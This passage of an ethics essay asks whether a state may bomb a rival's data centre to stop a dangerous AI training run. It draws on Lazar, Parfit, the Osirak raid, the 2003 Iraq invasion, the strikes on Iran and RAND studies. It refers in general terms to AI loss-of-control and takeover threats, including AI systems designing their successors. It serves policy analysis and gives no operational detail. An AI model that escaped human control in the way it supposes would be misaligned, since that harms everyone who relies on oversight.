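Huntsman uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to make a similar point. Soviet missiles in Cuba would have made an attack on the United States more destructive and shortened the warning time. The danger of doing nothing therefore rose even if the Soviet Union was no more willing to attack than before. But an American airstrike would probably have led to a global nuclear war, which would have been far worse than living with the missiles. President Kennedy later admitted that he might have ordered the airstrike if he had not had several days to deliberate in secret.

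Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that AI will almost certainly kill everyone may reasonably accept a higher risk of war. But even if the risk of catastrophe is high, a strike may not lower it by much. If superintelligence is nearly certain to be fatal and bombing one data centre delays it by three months, R<sub>0</sub> and R<sub>1</sub> are almost the same. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the threat of force sustaining a worldwide ban, so that many runs never start. Most of the benefit would then come from countries obeying the ban, and State A would have to show that they would not have obeyed without the bombing.

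### Lazar on risk and rights

So far the formula has treated all deaths alike, whoever causes them. Someone who believes in rights might refuse to use it for that reason. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers an alternative rule, modelled on criminal trials, that would permit killing only if it was justified beyond reasonable doubt. He concludes that this fixed threshold does not work, and prefers to build rights into the theory of decisions under risk. A government can then multiply probabilities by values, as long as the values reflect how wrong it is to kill an innocent person.

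In *Risky Killing* (2017), Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is a greater wrong when the victim was more likely to be innocent. He compares two demolition workers. One blows up a building with a 1 per cent chance that somebody is trapped inside. The other hears a voice, puts the chance at 80 per cent and goes ahead anyway. Each kills a trapped man. Lazar thinks the second worker has done something worse, and is not merely more to blame, because going ahead at 80 per cent shows less respect for the man's life and leaves his safety more to luck.

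The same reasoning applies when a killer is unsure whether the victim is liable. Lazar illustrates this with an artificial scale for intentional killing. The wrong of killing an innocent person counts as 100 if the killer was certain of the victim's innocence, and falls towards 50 as the killer becomes more confident that the victim is liable. If the victim has an even chance of being liable, the wrong is 75 if the victim is innocent and zero otherwise, so the expected wrong is 37.5. If the chance of liability is 10 per cent, the expected wrong is 85.5.

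State A does not intend to kill anyone in the data centre, so the scale does not apply exactly, but its proportions are still useful. An engineer who may have hidden alarming test results could have an even chance of being liable. A cleaner is almost certainly innocent, and killing the cleaner would be nearly three times as bad in expectation as killing the engineer. Everyone in State B's building is a civilian, and Lazar (2015) uses the same idea to explain that killing civilians in war is worse than killing soldiers because civilians are much more likely to be innocent.

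Lazar thinks this extra wrong remains even when the killing is justified as the lesser evil. If a collapsing building would crush a school, the demolition worker may be right to blow it up, but the greater the chance that someone is inside, the more good the demolition must do. For State A, giving the forty deaths extra weight makes little difference to the comparison. Even if each counted as a thousand deaths, the total would be 40,000, far less than 16.4 million expected lives.

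Rights matter more when State A considers the war. If State A gave deaths in a war it had provoked twice the weight of deaths it had failed to prevent, the expected toll would rise from 10 million to the equivalent of 20 million, and the strike would no longer pass the test. On Hurka's view, State A could not exclude those deaths by blaming State B for retaliating.

People in other countries have a particularly strong complaint, since they would face the famine without having had any say in the strike. Blum and Luban (2014), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, describe force as a transfer of risk, in which a state makes itself safer by putting outsiders in more danger. They argue that each state must accept some reasonable level of danger, because a right to reduce its own risk to zero in this way would remove every limit on preventive force.

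Blum and Luban were writing mainly about when to stop fighting terrorists, and a state might reasonably tolerate an occasional bombing but not a risk of extinction. Their test for irrational fear is still useful, though. They suspect a mistake when people demand far more protection from foreign enemies than from crime, disease or environmental hazards. If State A lets its own companies run a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, or spends almost nothing on preventing pandemics, it probably has no good reason to find the same risk unbearable when it comes from State B.

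### People who would never be born

All these figures leave out future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for perhaps a billion years. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater.

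Bostrom estimated in 2013 that 10<sup>16</sup> more people could live on Earth if it stayed habitable for another billion years and supported a billion people at a time. If all of them count as much as people alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves ten trillion expected lives. The strike that failed the test would easily pass it, and so would almost any other act of war that made extinction very slightly less likely. Fanaticism would then be a problem even at probabilities that aren't absurdly low.

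But the people who might never be born because of a nuclear war would have to count too. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the billion-death war would leave humanity unable to recover and eventually extinct. A 1 per cent chance of that war would then add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, exactly cancelling the benefit of the strike. Counting future people therefore does not automatically favour State A, because it makes the number of immediate deaths almost irrelevant and leaves the decision to depend on two very uncertain chances of extinction.

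There is also a good argument for leaving these people out. Someone who is never conceived loses no life and suffers no wrong, whereas a technician killed by a bomb plainly does. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On McMahan's account, every part of a just cause must help prevent or correct a wrong, and it is hard to see who would be wronged by not existing.

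Many people nevertheless feel that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss beyond the deaths of those alive at the time. They can consistently believe this and deny that it justifies killing. The loss could be an excellent reason to pay for safety research, delay a profitable product or accept strict regulation, since none of these violates anyone's right to life. But a catastrophe would kill children who will be born before it happens, so State A should count them in full, just as it should count the children who would die in a war.

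## Can the justification be kept from abuse?

So far, State A has sincerely believed that State B's training run could kill everyone, and has considered a strike for that reason alone. A government that only wanted to cripple a competitor could give the same reason, and other countries would struggle to tell the two apart. A government could also abuse the justification without lying, because one that already wants an attack can easily persuade itself that the danger is real.

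Nobody has yet bombed a data centre to prevent a loss of control over AI. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on suspected weapons programmes, which the attackers also justified by pointing to a future catastrophe that might never happen.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of two French-supplied research reactors at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. In its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Israel claimed to know from completely reliable sources that Iraq had designed the reactor to produce atomic bombs for use against Israeli cities. It said the reactor would be running by July or September, and that bombing it after that could spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. Israel therefore believed it would soon lose its last chance to act, as State A might in the final week of a training run.

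Israel had good reason to suspect Iraq's intentions. In 1975 Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase of the reactors the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, though he does not appear to have made the threat that the letter attributed to him. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Saddam ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a bomb in defiance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq had signed. This claim comes from the memoir of an Iraqi physicist whose reliability others have questioned.

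The evidence about the reactor itself was much weaker. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about five kilograms of plutonium. Israel thought the reactor could produce eight kilograms a year, but the French estimated four and the Iraqis only two. French technicians worked at the site continuously. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times unnoticed. Reiter concludes that inspectors or technicians would probably have caught them, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

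In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. They noted that international inspectors had found Iraq's safeguards satisfactory and that Israel, unlike Iraq, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One speaker in the debate rejected Israel's claim of self-defence under Article 51 because Israel had not faced an imminent attack that was "irrefutably proved and demonstrated". The United States also suspended deliveries of military aircraft to Israel (Jewish Virtual Library, *Israel Foreign Ministry Statement on Suspension of Delivery of U.S. Aircraft*).

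Historians still disagree about what the raid did to Iraq's weapons effort. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter thinks Saddam was already pursuing a bomb, but agrees that the raid probably made Saddam more determined. Saddam released a leading nuclear physicist from prison and put him to work in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

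The raid on Iraq's reactor can also be reasonably defended. After losing the reactor, Iraq switched from plutonium to enriching uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer describes as a harder and slower route. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. According to a military thesis described in History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, the strike bought time and drew the world's attention, but Israel could gain this benefit only once because later targets would be hidden or better protected.

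The raid therefore probably delayed one route to a bomb but led Iraq to put far more resources into another. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a nuclear weapon, and a much larger war, fought over Kuwait, stopped it. If State B reacted in the same way, it could be training a larger model elsewhere while State A's inspectors documented the ruined data centre.

Osirak is a better example of how an exception grows than of a pretext, because Israel probably did fear an Iraqi bomb. Israel announced in the same letter that it would never allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy that became known as the Begin Doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 and attacked Iran in 2025.

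### The 2002 strategy and the invasion of Iraq

The Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 turned a similar idea into general policy: "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction" (reprinted in *Reading the American Past*). The catastrophe-based view also lets the size of a possible harm make up for doubt about whether it will happen.

As a safeguard, the strategy also warned other nations not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". But it provided no way to judge whether a government was doing so, so the warning restrained only governments that chose to heed it. Critics immediately called the doctrine dangerous, though Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* points out that the United States had used and debated preventive force long before 2002. The change, PBS (2002) reported, was that fighting terrorism would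 take priority over Cold War deterrence and containment.

Six months later, the United States invaded Iraq. American intelligence agencies had estimated in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. They also believed it had biological weapons and perhaps 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. These suspected weapons were a major part of the administration's case for war, as the Arms Control Association recounts. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and by March had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The administration had this evidence against its main fear, but it attacked before the inspectors could finish.

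The American search after the invasion found no stockpiles. Charles Duelfer, who led it, told the Senate in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, according to RFE/RL. He thought Iraq had probably not kept any old chemical or biological weapons, although he could not completely rule it out. According to PBS (2004), he also found that Saddam had planned to resume his weapons programmes once UN sanctions ended. That was a reason to keep the sanctions, which were working, although it also let the war's defenders argue that the invasion may have prevented those programmes from resuming. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

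In its legal defence of the invasion of Iraq, the United States relied mainly on older Security Council resolutions about Iraqi disarmament. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the war illegal in 2004. The Council never condemned it, and could not have, because the United States and Britain would have vetoed the resolution. In 1981 the United States had voted to condemn Israel for destroying one Iraqi reactor. An attack on a data centre would most likely come from the United States or China, and either could veto any resolution condemning it.

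It is hard to know how many American officials believed what they told the public. Some may have exaggerated, and others had probably convinced themselves. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone designing a rule about AI, because a rule that punishes only deliberate lies would miss much of what went wrong in 2003.

### The attacks on Iran

Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 was far more advanced than Iraq's had been in 1981. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. On 22 June the United States also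 bombed Iran, hitting nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

There was strong evidence that Iran could build a bomb, but much less that it had decided to. In March, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that American agencies did not believe Iran was building one. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. Israel had other grounds for fear, because Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at it in 2024. State A has no comparable attack by State B to point to.

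Israel and the United States claimed to be acting in lawful self-defence. Iran and many international lawyers rejected the claim, and the American veto again ruled out a condemnation by the Security Council.

President Trump announced that the bombing had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites, but a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and at the end of 2025 the agency still could not verify what had happened to the enriched uranium, which its inspectors had measured regularly before the attack.

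On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the war spread to several Gulf states. If the danger from Iran's nuclear programme was a reason for this second attack, the first had postponed that danger by only eight months. A defender could reply that the delay was still worthwhile, or that by then the two governments also had other aims. The second reply would trouble anyone worried about abuse, because it means that a limited strike against a dangerous technology was followed within a year by a much broader war.

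Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer discussed such an attack long before it happened, in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief from International Security. She suggested that bombing works best against a country that has barely started its nuclear program, since it may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to want a deterrent. She put Iran in this second group and warned that an attack could lead it to acquire a bomb sooner.

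It is too early to say whether she was right. People still dispute whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon before either attack, how much of the programme survived, and whether those now in charge want a bomb more than their predecessors did. The best evidence about Osirak came from Iraqi scientists and records more than twenty years after the raid, and outsiders have nothing comparable from Iran.

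Braut-Hegghammer's distinction is awkward for State A because the countries close to superintelligence would be best able to start again after a raid. A country with few chips and engineers might give up, but it is also the least likely to be training a superintelligence.

### How much four cases can prove

These four attacks are a poor sample. They are famous partly because they were controversial, and attacks that quietly succeeded or that governments decided against attract less attention. The two attacks on Iran are also so closely connected that they could count as one case.

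A larger sample would include Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria did not rebuild it, and few governments protested. The sample would also have to include feared programmes that nobody bombed. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War and decided against it. China got the bomb, and the disaster that some Americans had feared did not follow. North Korea is a harder case for critics of force, because negotiations slowed its programme in the 1990s but it still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

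According to an introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many of the targeted programmes in his study were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. Accepting inspections has therefore often failed to protect a country from attack, although Iraq's intentions show that a safeguarded programme isn't necessarily harmless.

A bigger difficulty is that a successful strike removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose the Osirak reactor would have given Iraq a bomb by 1985. The raid would have prevented that bomb, and critics could still have said that the reactor would never have produced one. Researchers addressed this problem partly by studying the reactor's design and interviewing the people who ran it, but State A's investigators would have no finished model to study.

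Four cases are too few to establish how often preventive force succeeds or how often governments abuse it, but they do show ways it can fail. In 2003, a government with enormous intelligence resources was confident but wrong about Iraq's weapons. After a two-minute raid in 1981, Iraq started spending many times more on the weapon the raid was meant to prevent. Anyone who defends force against training runs needs to answer these two cases, even if they are exceptions.

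### What would tempt a state to attack

In the nuclear cases, the attackers mainly feared a hostile state with a new weapon. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from RAND, examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could create a similar fear. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that they think matter most:

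- how large and how fast the expected shift in the balance of power is
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Leaders feel the most pressure to attack when they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think whoever gets it first will keep the lead. The pressure falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. Governments can also reduce the pressure by making an attack less likely to work, for example by spreading their computing over several protected data centres.

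Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. If they are right, the most likely attacker is a state that already has AGI and wants to keep others from getting it. That state would have good reason to claim it was protecting the world from AGI, even though this could hardly be its real motive.

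The study is about power rather than loss of control, and none of its four variables depends on fear for humanity. A widely accepted right to use force against dangerous training runs could still affect those variables. The anger of other governments is one deterrent to attacking, and an attacker that could plausibly claim to be protecting everyone would probably face less of it. The justification would then weaken that deterrent for selfish states as well as sincere ones.

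Clark, who writes a newsletter about AI research, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are more likely to attack over it, but keeping them ignorant is hardly acceptable. People who judge proportionality by the expected catastrophe face the same dilemma. Their warnings might persuade a government to support a worldwide ban, but might also persuade it that superintelligence is worth fighting for.

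A later article by Burdette and three colleagues is also reassuring about the overall danger. According to RAND's summary, it examines six ways AI could lead to war, including preventive attacks and military accidents caused by a loss of control. The researchers consider all six unlikely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to calm a crisis and nuclear weapons make aggression extremely risky.

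Rendall and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on the triple risk of an AI race, give further reasons for doubt. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not work. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. Rendall and colleagues make an exception for cases where a rival could gain a decisive advantage. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

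Most of these reasons would protect a powerful country better than a weak one. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not protect State B if it has no nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel or the United States attacked them, whereas China and North Korea built theirs without being bombed. Governments that abuse a right to stop training runs will probably do so against countries that cannot retaliate, even though those countries are the least likely to build a superintelligence.

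Rendall and colleagues also describe how a government might come to believe in a false threat. They see little sign in China's public words or actions that it is racing to build superintelligence, though many Americans think it is. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they gain from looser regulation if the government fears falling behind. Groups with inside information and something to gain also exaggerated foreign threats in earlier arms races. State A should therefore be careful with evidence about State B that comes from State B's commercial competitors.

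### Applying the rule to the United States

A moral rule about force has to apply to every state, including the one that proposes it. Under the catastrophe-based view, it doesn't matter who owns the computers. The danger is presumably greatest where companies are training the most capable models, and American companies lead the field. President Trump has himself insisted that "we are leading China, and all others". The rule would therefore permit force against the United States before any other country.

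The justification would allow many states to use such force, since China, Russia, Brazil and State B would each have as much reason as State A to claim that they were protecting their citizens. An American who supports bombing a Chinese data centre for humanity's sake needs to explain why China may not bomb one in Texas for the same reason.

An AI that nobody can control will not obey an elected government, so one possible answer, that the United States is a democracy, is not enough. Democracy would matter a good deal if the danger were that one country might dominate the others. A democracy might regulate its companies better, but this has to be shown. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

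Another answer is that American companies are more careful. If independent inspectors confirmed this, the difference would matter, because a safer run carries less expected harm. But State B's company also thinks it is being careful. Every government will think the same of its own companies, and few will let foreign inspectors check.

Applying the justification equally to every country is a problem mainly for people who want a right to attack and do not expect anyone else to use it. Some supporters of the catastrophe-based view can accept equal application. Yudkowsky wants American runs to stop along with everyone else's, and *Superintelligence Strategy* treats American projects as exposed to sabotage just as Chinese ones are.

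Even if the rule applied equally to every state, in practice only a few strong states could act on it, and they would decide for themselves when its conditions had been met. State B could not bomb Texas, just as Iraq could not have bombed Israel's reactor at Dimona, which was under no international safeguards. Luban worried that a general licence would cause too many wars, but this one might instead cause a small number, always waged by strong states against weaker ones.

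### Has the attacker stopped?

If the justification applies equally to all states, State A should have stopped its own comparable training runs before it uses force against State B's. Stopping them is a sacrifice, so it is better evidence than official statements of whether a government fears a catastrophe or a rival's lead.

To be useful, the test would have to define "comparable" by a run's purpose as well as its size, so that State A could not pass by stopping its largest commercial model while keeping a smaller one that was designing its own successors. The test should also cover secret and military projects. Other countries would need to be able to verify that State A's runs had stopped, and State A would have to keep them stopped after the attack. State A should also promise not to copy State B's model or recruit State B's engineers to continue the work.

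Yudkowsky's moratorium passes the test, provided the United States has joined it. American officials who threatened foreign data centres while their own companies kept training would fail it, even if they cited him. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also passes as written, because the same computing limit applies to the United States, China and every other member. A member that had secretly exceeded the limit would fail, even if it used Article XII against someone else.

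The sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes fails the test as a response to loss of control, because each power would keep developing AI while threatening its rivals' most dangerous projects. It might pass a narrower version of the test. A state that continued ordinary training but verifiably refused to let AI systems take over its AI research could sincerely object to a rival that allowed this. The CNAS report fails more clearly, because it recommends preparing to steal or copy Chinese AGI technology. So does the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively most likely, in which a state uses force to keep its own monopoly.

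One objection is that a sincere government may be afraid to stop first. State A might think that both projects are dangerous but its own is less so, and that if it paused alone, State B would reach superintelligence sooner. This is a fair reason not to stop years in advance, but a much weaker reason to refuse a joint pause under inspection, or to restart after State B's data centre has been destroyed. A government that will not promise to stop even if its rival stops is asking others to accept a danger that it would not accept from anyone else.

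The test is too easy for countries with hardly any AI industry. Such a state has no large runs to stop, so it would pass without giving anything up, even if its motive for attacking State B were envy or an old quarrel. Other governments would need different evidence, such as whether it had offered State B a treaty or had worried about similar dangers from friendly states.

The test would also be unfair if applied to every weapon. In 1981 the Security Council called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors, and Saddam complained to his physicists that Israel was allowed a nuclear programme while Iraq was not. But Israel could sincerely fear an Iraqi bomb while keeping its own, because it was worried about what Saddam would do with one. The danger of losing control of an AI does not depend in the same way on who owns it, so a state's own training runs are strong evidence that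 its fear is not sincere.

A government can also pass the test and still be wrong, because passing shows only that it believes its stated reason for attacking. The officials who believed that Iraq had chemical weapons would have been just as mistaken if the United States had first destroyed its own. The International Court of Justice had a similar reason for refusing to defer to a government's good faith in the *Oil Platforms* case. Failing the test is still good evidence that a government's stated reason is not its real one.

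### Self-defence and humanitarian intervention

Defenders of preventive force can reply that governments abuse every justification for war. In 1939 Germany faked a Polish attack on a German radio station just before it invaded Poland. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and falsely accused Ukraine of genocide. Yet few people conclude that countries should give up the right to defend themselves, or that outsiders must always stand by during a massacre. Defenders can argue that the risk of abuse is likewise not enough reason to rule out force against a training run that threatens everyone.

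This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the possibility of abuse is enough to reject the justification. A rule can be worth having even if some people abuse it. A country that could not legally resist an invasion would be helpless, so people accept that some aggressors will falsely claim to be victims. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, and that force could prevent it, can accept a risk of false claims for the same reason.

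But claims of self-defence are easier to check. An armed attack leaves craters, bodies and troops across a border, and other countries can compare this evidence with what the attacker says. Within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 141 states had voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn it. A false claim about a training run could take much longer to disprove. If State A bombed State B's data centre and no catastrophe followed, State A would say that the strike had worked, whether or not it had lied about the danger.

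Humanitarian intervention is a less helpful comparison than the defenders suppose. The victims of a massacre are usually visible, and many may be begging for help, whereas State B's citizens have asked for nothing. Yet even in the case of a massacre, most states have never accepted that one country may intervene on humanitarian grounds whenever it thinks fit. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, and the legality of the bombing is still disputed. When UN members agreed in 2005 that the world has a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, they left decisions about force to the Council.

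If force against training runs followed that example, State A would have to persuade the Council before it attacked. State A would find such a right much harder to abuse than one it could exercise alone, particularly if it also had to stop its own runs and let inspectors confirm that it had. But the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves, so the Council could authorise force against State B but not against the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence.
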